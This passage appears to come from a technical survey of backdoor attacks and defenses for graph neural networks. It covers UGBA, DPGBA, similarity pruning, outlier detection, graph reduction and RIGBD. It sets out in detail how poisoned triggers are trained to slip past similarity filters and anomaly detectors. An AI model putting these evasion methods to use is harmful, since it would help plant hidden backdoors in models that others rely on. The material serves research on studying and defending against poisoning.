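A small two-layer neural network takes the target node's features as input and outputs the features of the trigger nodes and a table of scores for the links between those nodes. The attack rounds these scores to 0 or 1 to build the trigger, but it computes gradients from the unrounded scores because rounding has no useful gradient for adjusting them.

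A neural network can't easily obey a hard rule like the similarity constraint, so Dai and colleagues turn it into a penalty. A trigger edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ costs

$$\max\big(0,\ T-\mathrm{sim}(u,v)\big),$$

and the similarity loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the total cost of all trigger edges. This form of penalty is called a hinge loss. With $T=0.5$, an edge with a similarity of 0 adds 0.5 to the loss, an edge at 0.4 adds 0.1 and an edge at 0.82 adds nothing. Making an edge more similar than $T$ brings no further reduction, so beyond that point only the success of the attack shapes the trigger. The total covers triggers for every node in the training graph rather than just the poisoned ones, because the attacker will later need triggers for nodes that nobody has seen yet.

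**The two-level optimization.** The generator trains against a surrogate GCN. A surrogate trained once on clean data would be a poor guide, because the victim's model will have trained on the triggers. The surrogate therefore has to train on them too, and each change to the triggers changes the surrogate. Write $f_s$ for the surrogate, $\mathcal{V}_L$ for the honestly labeled nodes, $\mathcal{V}_P$ for the poisoned ones and, as before, $\tilde v_i$ for node $v_i$ with its trigger attached. The surrogate minimizes

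$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_L} \ell\big(f_s(v_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_P} \ell\big(f_s(\tilde v_i), y_t\big),$$

which is what a victim would do with the poisoned graph. The generator, with weights $\theta_g$, solves

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}} \ell\big(f_s^*(\tilde v_i), y_t\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_c,$$

where $f_s^*$ is the surrogate after training on the current triggers. The first term pushes every triggered node toward the target class, and $\beta$ sets how much the similarity penalty counts.

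Training the surrogate to completion after every change to the generator would take too long, so UGBA trains it for five steps, updates the generator once, and repeats. It also treats the surrogate's weights as fixed during the generator's update, so it doesn't have to trace how different triggers would have changed those weights. These shortcuts make the attack fast. On one graphics card, training on OGB-arxiv took 41.8 seconds, compared with 37.7 seconds for GTA, and generating each trigger at test time took about two milliseconds.

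**The choice of nodes to poison.** Random selection, as in SBA and GTA, may waste several poisoned nodes on near-duplicates. UGBA looks for representative nodes, on the reasoning that a trigger that works on a typical node should also work on others like it. It trains a GCN on the honest labels and takes the internal vector $h_i$ that this model computes for each unlabeled node. It then sorts the nodes by predicted class, leaves out the target class and divides each remaining class into clusters of similar vectors. Each node gets the score

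$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c\rVert_2 + \lambda\cdot\deg(v_i),$$

where $h_c$ is the center of the node's cluster and $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of links. The second term is there because a false label on a well-connected node could harm predictions for many neighbors, and someone might notice. The attacker takes equally many nodes from each cluster. With 160 poisoned nodes and 39 classes to cover on OGB-arxiv, that comes to about four per class.

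The paper's stated rule is to select the nodes with the highest scores. By its formula, those would be the best-connected nodes and the ones farthest from the center, the opposite of what the method is meant to select. "Highest" is probably a slip for "lowest". Dai and colleagues released the selected nodes for each graph with their code, so others can check which rule they applied.

### UGBA against Prune

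With the small budgets, UGBA succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on all four graphs, with or without pruning. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three architectures.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Prune's cut-off | UGBA's $T$ | No defense | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 96.95 | 98.89 | 95.30 |
| Pubmed | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 92.27 | 92.87 | 93.06 |
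| Flickr | 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 97.43 | 90.34 | 96.81 |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 96.59 | 93.07 | 90.95 |

The attack does better with Prune than without it on Cora, and very slightly better on Pubmed, though the Pubmed difference is too small to mean much. Prune may help the attacker because each honest edge it removes gives the surviving trigger more weight in the target's sum, just as a node with fewer neighbors was easier to flip in the toy model.

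The Flickr figure of 90.34 percent is lower almost entirely because of GAT. Under Prune, UGBA succeeds 99.9 percent of the time against GCN and 98.9 percent against GraphSage. Against GAT, it averages 72.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 27.5 over five runs.

The average success rate for Cora under Prune is given as 98.89 percent, but it should be 99.6 percent according to the detailed results, which list 99.6 for each of GCN, GraphSage and GAT. The GraphSage and GAT entries also have identical clean accuracy and standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. If one of those two entries is wrong and the average is right, the true success rate for that entry is about 97.5 percent. The conclusion is the same in either case, since the attack nearly always succeeds.

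According to the same paper, UGBA also gets past GNNGuard, with success rates of 99.91 percent on Flickr and 96.88 percent on OGB-arxiv, plausibly because GNNGuard relies on the same similarity that the trigger imitates. But *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan et al., 2026) later reported a success rate of 0.00 percent for UGBA against GNNGuard on Flickr, so the earlier Flickr number may depend on details of the setup.

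For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran two node injection attacks, TDGIA and AGIA, which attach malicious nodes at test time without poisoning the training data. Against a GCN with Prune, both succeeded about 77 percent of the time on Flickr and 66 percent on OGB-arxiv. UGBA reached 99.91 and 94.05 percent, but it needs access to the training data. The success of the injection attacks means that filtering dissimilar edges offers limited protection even when the model has never trained on a trigger.

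### Which parts of the attack matter

To see what each component adds, Dai and colleagues tested three reduced versions of UGBA on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. They removed the similarity loss by setting $\beta$ to 0, replaced node selection with random choice, or did both. They retuned each version on validation data so that unsuitable settings wouldn't put it at a disadvantage.

Under Prune+LD, the full attack beat both versions that lacked the similarity loss by a large margin, though the paper plots these results without giving the numbers. The version with random node selection also did worse than the full attack, and its success varied much more between runs. Careful node selection therefore makes the attack stronger and more reliable, but the similarity loss gets the trigger through the filter.

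A second experiment, with Prune+LD and a GCN, supports this more directly. It varied the threshold $T$ from 0 to 1 on Pubmed and from 0.6 to 1 on OGB-arxiv. The attack needed a $T$ above 0.2 on Pubmed and above 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These values nearly match the defender's cut-offs on the two graphs, as one would expect if the filter stops triggers only by their edge similarity. The boundary is approximate, since the attack still worked in the main experiments on OGB-arxiv, which used a $T$ of 0.8.

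The size of the trigger matters less. The table shows UGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv in percent for triggers of one to five nodes.

| Trigger nodes | No defense | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| 4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 89.0 |

Nearly all of the gain in attack success from larger triggers comes from the second node, although the paper describes success as rising with trigger size. A fifth node lowers the success rate under Prune+LD. Each extra node adds edges that must meet the similarity constraint, which may be why nodes beyond the second help so little.

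The number of poisoned nodes has a clearer effect. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues varied it from 80 to 480, and without a defense, every attack improved as more nodes were poisoned. UGBA's lead was widest when the fewest nodes were poisoned, where poor choices of nodes hurt the other attacks most. With Prune+LD, the success rates of SBA and GTA stayed near zero throughout, while UGBA continued to work.

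### Why moving the cut-off does not help

A defender might respond to UGBA by pruning more aggressively. Whether this can work depends on how the similarities of trigger edges compare with those of clean edges. For a similarity cut-off $c$, let $p(c)$ be the share of clean edges that fall below it and $q(c)$ the share of attachment edges that do. Pruning is useful when $q(c)$ is much larger than $p(c)$. Against GTA on OGB-arxiv, Prune removed nearly all the triggers and about 10 percent of the clean edges, so $q$ was close to 1 and $p$ close to 0.1.

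If the attachment edges have the same distribution of similarities as clean edges, $q(c)$ equals $p(c)$ at every cut-off, so deleting 90 percent of the attachment edges also deletes 90 percent of the clean ones. The filter then does no better than removing edges at random, and changing $c$ only changes how much of the graph is lost.

The attacker can do even better by choosing a $T$ in the upper part of the range for clean edges. Any cut-off at or below $T$ then misses every trigger edge that meets the constraint, so the defender can't remove any of those trigger edges without also removing all the clean edges below $T$. This may be why Prune did so little on OGB-arxiv. It lowered UGBA's success rate from 96.59 to 93.07 percent, while detaching a random tenth of the triggers at test time would have lowered it to about 87 percent.

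Pan and colleagues measured how similar trigger nodes are to their neighbors. They computed the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbors, then averaged the results over all nodes of a given kind.

| Graph | Clean nodes | GTA trigger nodes | UGBA trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | −0.117 | 0.158 |
| Pubmed | 0.265 | −0.046 | 0.202 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | −0.106 | 0.277 |
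| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | −0.101 | 0.800 |

GTA's trigger nodes are easy to separate from clean nodes on every graph. The average similarity for UGBA's trigger nodes is slightly below the clean average, by only 0.035 on OGB-arxiv. These averages are for whole neighborhoods, not single edges, so they don't give $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ directly. But they show that the similarity constraint moved the triggers most of the way to the clean range.

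Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the other trigger nodes. Most neighbors of a trigger node belong to the trigger itself, so making the node resemble its target raises only part of the total. In symbols, if a share $\alpha_t$ of its neighbors are poisoned targets and all feature vectors have length 1, the similarity is at most

$$\alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the higher of the node's average similarities to its trigger neighbors and to any other neighbors. If one neighbor in three is the target and $s$ is 0.1, the total can't exceed 0.4, even when the node copies its target perfectly.

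This explanation doesn't quite fit UGBA, because it assumes that the attack enforces similarity only on the attachment edge, whereas UGBA's hinge loss also covers the edges inside the trigger. If every trigger edge on Cora had a similarity of at least 0.5, the UGBA figure in the table could not be below 0.5. The measured figure is 0.158, so the penalty may have enforced the constraint only partly in that run, or the run may have used a lower $T$. That similarity was still high enough to get past a cut-off of around 0.1.

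On Cora, a stricter cut-off of 0.5 would catch any trigger edge that fell short of the attacker's threshold. But clean nodes have an average similarity of only 0.177 to their neighborhoods, so the filter would also remove most clean edges and leave the model with little except each node's own features. On OGB-arxiv, raising the cut-off above 0.8 would quickly reach the similarity range where most clean edges lie.

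The attacker also has an advantage in setting the threshold. Dai and colleagues suggest choosing $T$ from the average edge similarity of the graph, which the attacker can compute from the training data without knowing the defense. The defender sees the same data but has no similar way to choose a threshold, since a backdoor barely changes validation accuracy.

Later papers tried other cut-offs without solving the problem. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) tested an attack on condensation, which replaces a large training graph with a small synthetic one. Deleting the 20 percent of edges that joined the least similar nodes in the condensed graph reduced the attack's success only a little but reduced clean accuracy considerably. However, the edges of a synthetic graph come from an optimization, so low similarity may not mean the same thing as in a real graph.

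*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) used Prune with a fixed similarity cut-off of 0.2 to test an attack on models that combine graphs with language models. This cut-off matches the 2023 value for Pubmed, but it would remove very few edges from a graph like OGB-arxiv, where the least similar tenth of edges have similarities up to about 0.8. An attack can therefore appear to withstand Prune only because the cut-off was too low for the graph.

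Even with a sensible cut-off, Prune is now a weak test of a new attack. *E-SAGE* (2024), which proposes a defense based on explanations of the model's predictions, points out that UGBA was optimized against Prune, and any later attacker can copy UGBA's hinge loss. Attack papers still test against Prune, as *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) does, but a high success rate against it is little evidence of how the attack would fare against a defense that looks at anything besides edges between dissimilar nodes.

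A defense could look for edges whose two ends are too similar. On Cora, an attack that fully met its threshold of 0.5 would create edges with far more similar ends than most genuine edges have, and an upper cut-off might find them. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* later based a defense on excessive similarity. A defense could also examine the trigger nodes themselves. UGBA's constraint compares the two ends of an edge, but it doesn't require the trigger features or their size to be typical of the graph, and in 2024 a defense that searched for outlier nodes found UGBA's triggers.

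## 2024: removing outlier nodes, and triggers that pass as ordinary nodes

UGBA's similarity loss makes a trigger node's features point in the same direction as its target's, but it doesn't limit their magnitude. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this makes the triggers easy to find as outliers. In a two-dimensional projection of Pubmed's node features, the trigger nodes of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes. They argue that a model learns to associate a label with an extreme pattern more easily than with an ordinary one, so a generator trained for attack success tends to produce extreme features unless it is constrained.

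### Same direction, abnormal length

Suppose every clean node has two features and a feature vector of length 1. The target is (0.6, 0.8) and its three honest neighbors are each (0.8, 0.6). An attacker adds a trigger node with the features (6, 8). Its cosine similarity to the target is

$$\frac{0.6\cdot 6+0.8\cdot 8}{1\cdot 10}=1,$$

which is the highest possible value. The honest neighbors score only 0.96, so Prune would delete their edges first. But the trigger's vector is ten times as long as any clean one.

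The extra length also makes the trigger effective. The plain average of the target, its neighbors and the trigger node is (1.8, 2.12), which has a length of about 2.8. An average of clean vectors cannot be longer than 1, so the model can learn the backdoor as a simple rule that a long average means the target class.

Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, measured something similar on real graphs. They took the average features of the trigger nodes and of the nodes they attach to, and computed the distance between the two. (DBLP is another citation graph, with 17,716 nodes.)

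| Graph | SBA-Gen | UGBA | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.3 | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| Pubmed | 0.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| DBLP | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| OGB-arxiv | 1.4 | 44.2 | 5,031.2 |

SBA-Gen draws its trigger features from the statistics of real nodes, so the distances between its triggers and their targets are a rough guide to what is normal. UGBA's triggers are much closer to their targets than GTA's, but still 4 to 32 times as far away as SBA-Gen's.

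### Filtering by reconstruction error

Zhang and Dai's defense, which they call outlier detection (OD), uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If the autoencoder is trained mostly on ordinary nodes, it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly.

The autoencoder is DOMINANT, which Ding, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks*, designed for finding anomalies in graphs. A GCN turns each node and its surroundings into a short vector, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $Z$. One decoder rebuilds the features from $Z$ and gives $\hat X$. The other rebuilds the links as $\hat A = \sigma(ZZ^T)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, so it predicts a link between two nodes whose vectors have a large product. In the form that *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly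 Detection* (2023) gives, the score of node $i$ is

$$s_i = \lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2 + \eta\,\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2,$$

where $x_i$ holds the node's features, $a_i$ is its row of the adjacency matrix, and $\eta$ sets how much the links count.

In the example above, an autoencoder that has learned to produce only vectors of length 1 might rebuild the trigger node (6, 8) as (0.6, 0.8), giving a feature error of 9. If it rebuilds an ordinary neighbor as (0.7, 0.7), the error is only 0.14.

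OD works as follows:

1. Train DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, triggers included.
2. Score every node and set a threshold $\tau$ that 3 percent of the nodes exceed.
3. Remove those nodes and train the GNN on the rest.
4. At test time, keep the autoencoder and $\tau$ fixed, and remove any node whose score is above $\tau$.

The last step needs a fixed threshold because the test graph contains so many triggers. On Cora, about 270 test nodes each receive a trigger of up to three nodes, so trigger nodes can outnumber the 540 or so real ones. Removing only the worst 3 percent would leave most of the trigger nodes in place.

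During training, OD has the opposite problem, because most of the nodes it removes are normal. Pubmed's training graph has about 15,900 nodes including the triggers, so OD removes about 480. The 40 triggers account for at most 120 of those, so at least three quarters are normal. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* criticizes existing defenses for often removing normal nodes, although clean accuracy barely changed in Zhang and Dai's tests. Like plain Prune, OD also leaves the false labels in place, unless the filter flags the poisoned node.

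The fixed share also limits how many trigger nodes OD can remove from the training graph. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the nodes with three-node triggers in their tests. At that rate, the graph would contain more than four times as many trigger nodes as a 3 percent cut-off removes. With so many triggers in the graph, the autoencoder might also learn to rebuild them well.

### OD against GTA and UGBA

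Zhang and Dai poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv. Without a defense, GTA succeeded between 88.1 and 92.5 percent of the time and UGBA between 92.5 and 98.2 percent. OD reduced both to 0.00 percent on every graph. It lowered the success rates of the two forms of SBA by at most 1.2 percentage points. SBA's triggers resemble real nodes, but the attacks never succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time even without a defense.

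An attack success rate of exactly zero is hard to explain on a graph like Pubmed, where the rate was still about 22 percent under Prune+LD even though that defense probably removed the backdoors almost completely. Zhang and Dai may have counted an attack as failed whenever the filter removed its trigger. If so, the zeros measure detection and aren't comparable with success rates under other defenses. Later papers also report conflicting figures for OD.

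The result probably owes more to the extreme triggers of GTA and UGBA than to DOMINANT's sensitivity, since DOMINANT is a weak detector that needs a large deviation to work. In *BOND*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022) compared 14 outlier detectors by how often each scored a random outlier above a random ordinary node. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one test, they planted outliers by giving nodes the features of very different real nodes, so each feature vector was normal on its own but out of place. DOMINANT scored 71.9 percent on Cora and 69.0 percent on Flickr. On a Reddit graph with real outliers, it scored 56.0 percent.

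Liu and colleagues also point out that a defender has no labeled outliers to help choose a detector or its settings. On Flickr, with all types of planted outlier combined, DOMINANT's score had a standard deviation of 12 points across settings. Memory is also a problem because the rebuilt adjacency matrix has one entry for every pair of nodes. For OGB-arxiv's training graph, that would be over 18 billion entries, so in practice the defender would have to train on samples of the graph.

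### How DPGBA builds ordinary-looking triggers

After OD, attackers could use either effective triggers that a filter could find or triggers that passed as ordinary nodes but seldom worked. Zhang and Dai designed the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack (DPGBA) to produce triggers that are effective and also pass as ordinary nodes. Like UGBA, DPGBA uses a small generator network and alternates between training the surrogate model and training the generator. It picks the nodes to poison at random, whereas UGBA selects them carefully.

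**The detector.** DPGBA trains the generator against a second network, a two-layer GCN that tries to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones. Let $f_d(v)$ be the probability that this detector gives to node $v$ being real. The two networks compete over

$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\ \mathcal{L}_D=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_s}\log f_d(v)+\sum_{g\in\mathcal{T}_P}\log\big(1-f_d(g)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_s$ is a set of real nodes, $\mathcal{T}_P$ is the set of triggers, and $\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the generator and the detector. The detector raises $\mathcal{L}_D$ by giving high probabilities to real nodes and low ones to triggers. The generator lowers it by making triggers that fool the detector. If the detector gives a trigger a probability of 0.1, the trigger contributes −0.11 to the sum. At 0.9, it contributes −2.30, which is much better for the generator. The detector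 takes 20 training steps for each step of the generator, so the generator always faces a fairly good opponent.

Real graphs contain outliers, and a generator could get past the detector by copying them. DPGBA therefore first runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps only the nodes that DOMINANT reconstructs well as the detector's examples of real nodes. For Cora, the reconstruction error can be at most one standard deviation above the mean. For the other graphs, the limit is a hundredth of a standard deviation above the mean, so nearly all of these examples have an error no higher than average.

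**Keeping the attack strong.** Triggers that only have to fool the detector succeed less often than GTA's or UGBA's, because the victim no longer has an extreme pattern to memorize. DPGBA adds a loss on the vectors that the surrogate computes for triggered nodes. Write $\tilde z_i$ for the surrogate's vector for node $v_i$ with its trigger attached, $z_j$ for its vector for an untouched node, and $S$ for cosine similarity. The loss is

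$$\mathcal{L}_E=-\sum_{i,j} S(\tilde z_i,\tilde z_j)\;-\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}_t}\log\frac{S(\tilde z_i,z_j)}{S(\tilde z_i,z_j)+\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{V}_t}S(\tilde z_i,z_k)},$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the labeled nodes of the target class and $k$ runs over the labeled nodes of other classes. The first sum rewards triggers that make all triggered nodes look alike to the model, whatever the nodes looked like before. The second rewards triggers that make them look like members of the target class and unlike everyone else. For instance, if a triggered node has a similarity of 0.9 to one target-class node and 0.1 to each of two others, that pair costs 0.20. With the two values swapped, it costs 2.94. (Cosine similarities can be negative, which would break the logarithm, so a working version presumably transforms them first.)

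The attack loss also changes slightly, weighting each node's term by $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability that the triggered node belongs to the target class. A node at $p=0.1$ counts 2.2 times as much as one at $p=0.9$, so training puts more emphasis on nodes where the attack is less successful. The generator minimizes $\mathcal{L}_T+\alpha\mathcal{L}_D+\beta\mathcal{L}_E$, where $\mathcal{L}_T$ is this weighted loss.

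Zhang and Dai removed these parts one at a time on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Without the detector, OD removed almost all the triggers. Without $\mathcal{L}_E$, the success rate was lower both with and without OD. Based on a separate test on Flickr, they recommend setting $\alpha$ to at least 1 and keeping $\beta$ close to it. With no defense in place, raising $\alpha$ to make the triggers look more ordinary weakened the attack.

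The additional computing cost is small. Training took 60.6 seconds on OGB-arxiv, about 19 seconds longer than UGBA.

### DPGBA against OD and Prune

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over GCN, GraphSage and GAT.

| Graph | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, OD | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.1 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Pubmed | 92.5 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Flickr | 94.9 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
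| OGB-arxiv | 98.2 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Against DPGBA, the OD filter does no better than chance. It lowers the attack's success rate by 0.8 to 2.8 points, while deleting a random 3 percent of the triggers would have lowered it by 2.8 or 2.9 points on each graph.

Switching to a different detector doesn't help. Zhang and Dai tested five others with a GCN, all based on rebuilding the graph or on telling real data from generated data. The largest drop was 3.4 points, on Cora.

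To test DPGBA against Prune, Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity loss to the attack. Its success rates were then 91.8 percent on Cora, 88.6 on Pubmed, 94.7 on Flickr and 90.4 on OGB-arxiv. Zhang and Dai call this comparable to UGBA, which scored between half a point and five points higher on every graph. The OD figures they report alongside these are identical to those from the main experiment, which suggests that they come from triggers trained without the similarity loss, so it's not certain that any single set of triggers got past both filters. Running Prune and OD together would be a harder test, though nothing obvious prevents an attacker from satisfying both constraints.

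### What is left for a filter to find

OD has the same problem with DPGBA that Prune had with UGBA. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the reconstruction errors of DPGBA's triggers cluster around the mean error of clean nodes. To remove most of the triggers, the defender would have to lower $\tau$ below that mean, which would also remove a large share of the clean nodes.

Imitating the target class makes the trigger even harder to find. In a graph with homophily, most papers in class 0 have neighbors from class 0, so an attacker who wants to pull another paper's vector toward class 0 without using extreme values would naturally give it neighbors that resemble class 0 papers. An autoencoder rebuilds these neighbors easily because its training data contains many similar nodes. The only remaining anomaly is that a paper from one area links to several papers from another, which is also true of some legitimate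 papers.

The trigger therefore also works partly as ordinary evidence for the target class. Zhang and colleagues found that DPGBA's triggers can sometimes fool even a model trained on clean data, so perfectly cleaning the training graph would not stop every attack.

However, trigger nodes that each look normal can still look strange as a group. The defense in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* checks how strongly a trigger's nodes correlate with one another. The paper tests it against a version of DPGBA that trains on an exact copy of the defender's model, and reports that two of the three trigger nodes escaped the initial detection, but the third exposed the whole trigger.

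### Graph reduction as an unplanned defense

Prune and OD each look for a particular sign of tampering, which an attacker can learn to avoid. Zhu and colleagues asked whether two techniques that shrink the training graph to make training more efficient might also remove backdoors, without looking for any such sign. On OGB-arxiv, keeping 30 percent of the nodes or of the edges cuts the memory GraphSage needs from 1,559 to 759 megabytes.

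**Coarsening** merges groups of nearby nodes into super-nodes. A super-node takes the most common label in its group, and its features are

$$x'_C=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|C|}}\sum_{i\in C}x_i,$$

where $C$ is the group and $|C|$ is its size. This can weaken a backdoor in two ways. If a poisoned node with the false label 0 merges with two honest nodes labeled 3, the super-node gets the label 3. And if a trigger node with a value of 8 in some feature merges with three nodes that have 0 there, the super-node's value is only 4.

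**Sparsification** removes edges and leaves the labels and features unchanged. Some methods choose the edges at random, while others favor edges to well-connected nodes or between nodes that share many neighbors.

Zhu and colleagues tested six methods of each kind against SBA, GTA and UGBA, using three-node triggers and running GCN, GraphSage and GAT five times each. Their poisoning rate of 5 percent would mean several thousand poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, far more than the 160 or 565 in the other papers. The table shows UGBA's success rate in percent for their default methods, which merge nodes with their neighbors or sample nodes and edges at random. The headings give the percentage of nodes (for coarsening) or edges (for sparsification) that remain.

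| Graph | No reduction | Coarsened, 70% | Coarsened, 30% | Sparsified, 70% | Sparsified, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93.4 | 67.9 | 35.8 | 91.1 | 75.1 |
| Pubmed | 83.1 | 66.4 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 57.9 |
| DBLP | 80.3 or 88.0 | 70.8 | 62.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| OGB-arxiv | 73.4 | 50.0 | 28.4 | 90.1 | 48.4 |

Coarsening weakened UGBA on every graph but never came close to stopping it. The settings that weakened it most also lowered clean accuracy. At 30 percent, clean accuracy fell from 85.3 to 75.3 percent on Cora and from 63.8 to 60.5 percent on OGB-arxiv, but by only about a point on Pubmed.

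The benefit of coarsening depends strongly on the architecture. With 70 percent of Pubmed's nodes left, UGBA's success rate fell from 81 to 49 percent for GraphSage and from 82 to 68 percent for GAT, but only from 86 to 81 percent for GCN. Coarsening is therefore a poor defense for GCN, the model that most of these papers use.

Sparsification sometimes made the attack stronger. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's success rate rose from 73.4 to 90.1 percent with 70 percent of the edges left. On Pubmed, GTA's rose from 86.0 to 97.7 percent with 30 percent left, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. On Cora, removing just a tenth of the edges raised GTA's success rate from 84.6 to 99.9 percent. UGBA's success rate against GAT on DBLP rose by more than 15 points with another method, Forest Fire, which keeps edges by spreading outward from a random node.

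Zhu and colleagues attribute this to sparsification also removing clean parts of the graph. On OGB-arxiv, with 70 percent of the edges left, sparsification cut off 83 percent of UGBA's triggers. But by their count, the poisoned nodes that still had a trigger made up 5.8 percent of the reduced graph, slightly more than the original 5 percent. Those nodes had also lost clean neighbors, which probably made the trigger easier for the model to learn.

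Their explanation for coarsening is less convincing. They attribute its effect mainly to triggers merging into fewer super-nodes. With 70 percent of the nodes left, this happened to 84 percent of UGBA's triggers on Pubmed but only 2.5 percent on OGB-arxiv, where the attack's success rate still fell by 23 points. About 16 percent of the false labels reverted to the original ones, which may have contributed to the drop.

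The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's baselines disagree. With no defense, GTA's success rate on Cora is 67.3 percent in the coarsening results and 84.6 percent in the sparsification results, though the settings are supposedly the same. On OGB-arxiv, the two rates are 37.0 and 60.2 percent. The coarsening results also list the same five success rates for SBA-Samp on Pubmed as on DBLP, which looks like a copying error. Small changes in these results therefore mean little, but both sets of results agree on the baseline for GTA on Pubmed, where its success rate rose.

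The ranking of the two techniques is reversed for structural attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) found that sparsification largely undid some of these attacks, including metattack, while coarsening made their damage worse. One possible reason is that structural attacks don't add false labels that a majority vote could correct, and merging the two nodes joined by a malicious edge permanently mixes their features. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect therefore can't tell which technique will work better.

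Zhu and colleagues did not test DPGBA. Coarsening doesn't rely on triggers being outliers, so it might weaken DPGBA about as much as it weakens UGBA.

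## 2024 to 2025: finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges at random

Prune and OD both detect triggers by their appearance, which an attacker can change. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defense based on a trigger's effect instead. A subgraph trigger acts on its target through the attachment edge, so removing that edge should abruptly change the prediction for the target. Removing a single clean edge rarely changes a prediction that much.

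Their method, Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense (RIGBD), works in five steps:

1. Train a GCN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
2. Drop each edge with probability β, run the model on what is left, and repeat this K times.
3. Score each labeled node by how much its prediction changed over the K rounds.
4. Infer the target class from the highest scores and flag the nodes that seem to be poisoned.
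5. Train a new model on the full graph, and lower its confidence in the target class on the flagged nodes.

RIGBD drops edges only to find the poisoned nodes. It restores every edge for the final training, so it corrects the model's response to the trigger without changing the graph.

A first version, *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, came out in June 2024 with tests on three graphs. Zhang and colleagues presented the final version, with six graphs in its main comparison, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025.

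### Dropping one edge at a time

The simplest way to apply the idea is to remove a node's edges one by one and record how much its prediction changes each time. Zhang and colleagues tried this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers. Removing an attachment edge usually changed the prediction far more than removing a clean edge, even though DPGBA's trigger nodes are designed to resemble ordinary ones. They found the same on Cora and Pubmed.

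The toy model from the first section shows why. A node has three clean neighbors with the value −1 and a trigger node with the value +9. Without the node's own value, the average is 6/4 = 1.5, which is positive. Dropping the edge to a clean neighbor raises the average to 7/3 ≈ 2.3 and leaves the class unchanged, but dropping the edge to the trigger node lowers it to −1 and flips the class.

An attacker can defeat this test by attaching the trigger with two edges. Suppose the node has two trigger neighbors, each with the value +9. The average is 15/5 = 3, and removing either trigger neighbor leaves it at 1.5. The class flips only when both are removed, which never happens if the defender removes one edge at a time. On OGB-arxiv with two attachment edges per trigger, dropping a trigger edge usually caused no larger a change than dropping a clean one.

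The one-by-one test is also slow, because it needs a separate run for each neighbor of each node. In a model with $L$ layers, each run covers every node within $L$ edges, a number that grows roughly as $d^L$ when nodes have $d$ edges on average. On OGB-arxiv the test took 42.56 seconds, while ten rounds of random dropping took 0.09 seconds. A 43-second delay once per training run would matter little to a defender, so on this graph the two-edge problem is the better reason to look for another method.

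### Dropping half of the edges at once

RIGBD drops many edges in the same round. Let $p_i$ be the model's class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph and $p_i^k$ its probabilities in round $k$. The node's score is

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^k\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Zhang and colleagues call $s(i)$ the prediction variance, although it is a sum of divergences and not a variance in the statistical sense.

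For example, a model might give a poisoned node a probability of 0.99 for the target class, which falls to 0.05 when a round of edge dropping cuts off the trigger. With two classes, that round adds about 2.9 to the node's score. A clean node whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 gains only 0.01.

The main experiments use β = 0.5 and K = 20. On average, a single attachment edge disappears in 10 of the 20 rounds, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving all of them. Two attachment edges disappear together with probability 0.25, so on average 5 rounds remove both. The chance that no round removes both is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3 percent.

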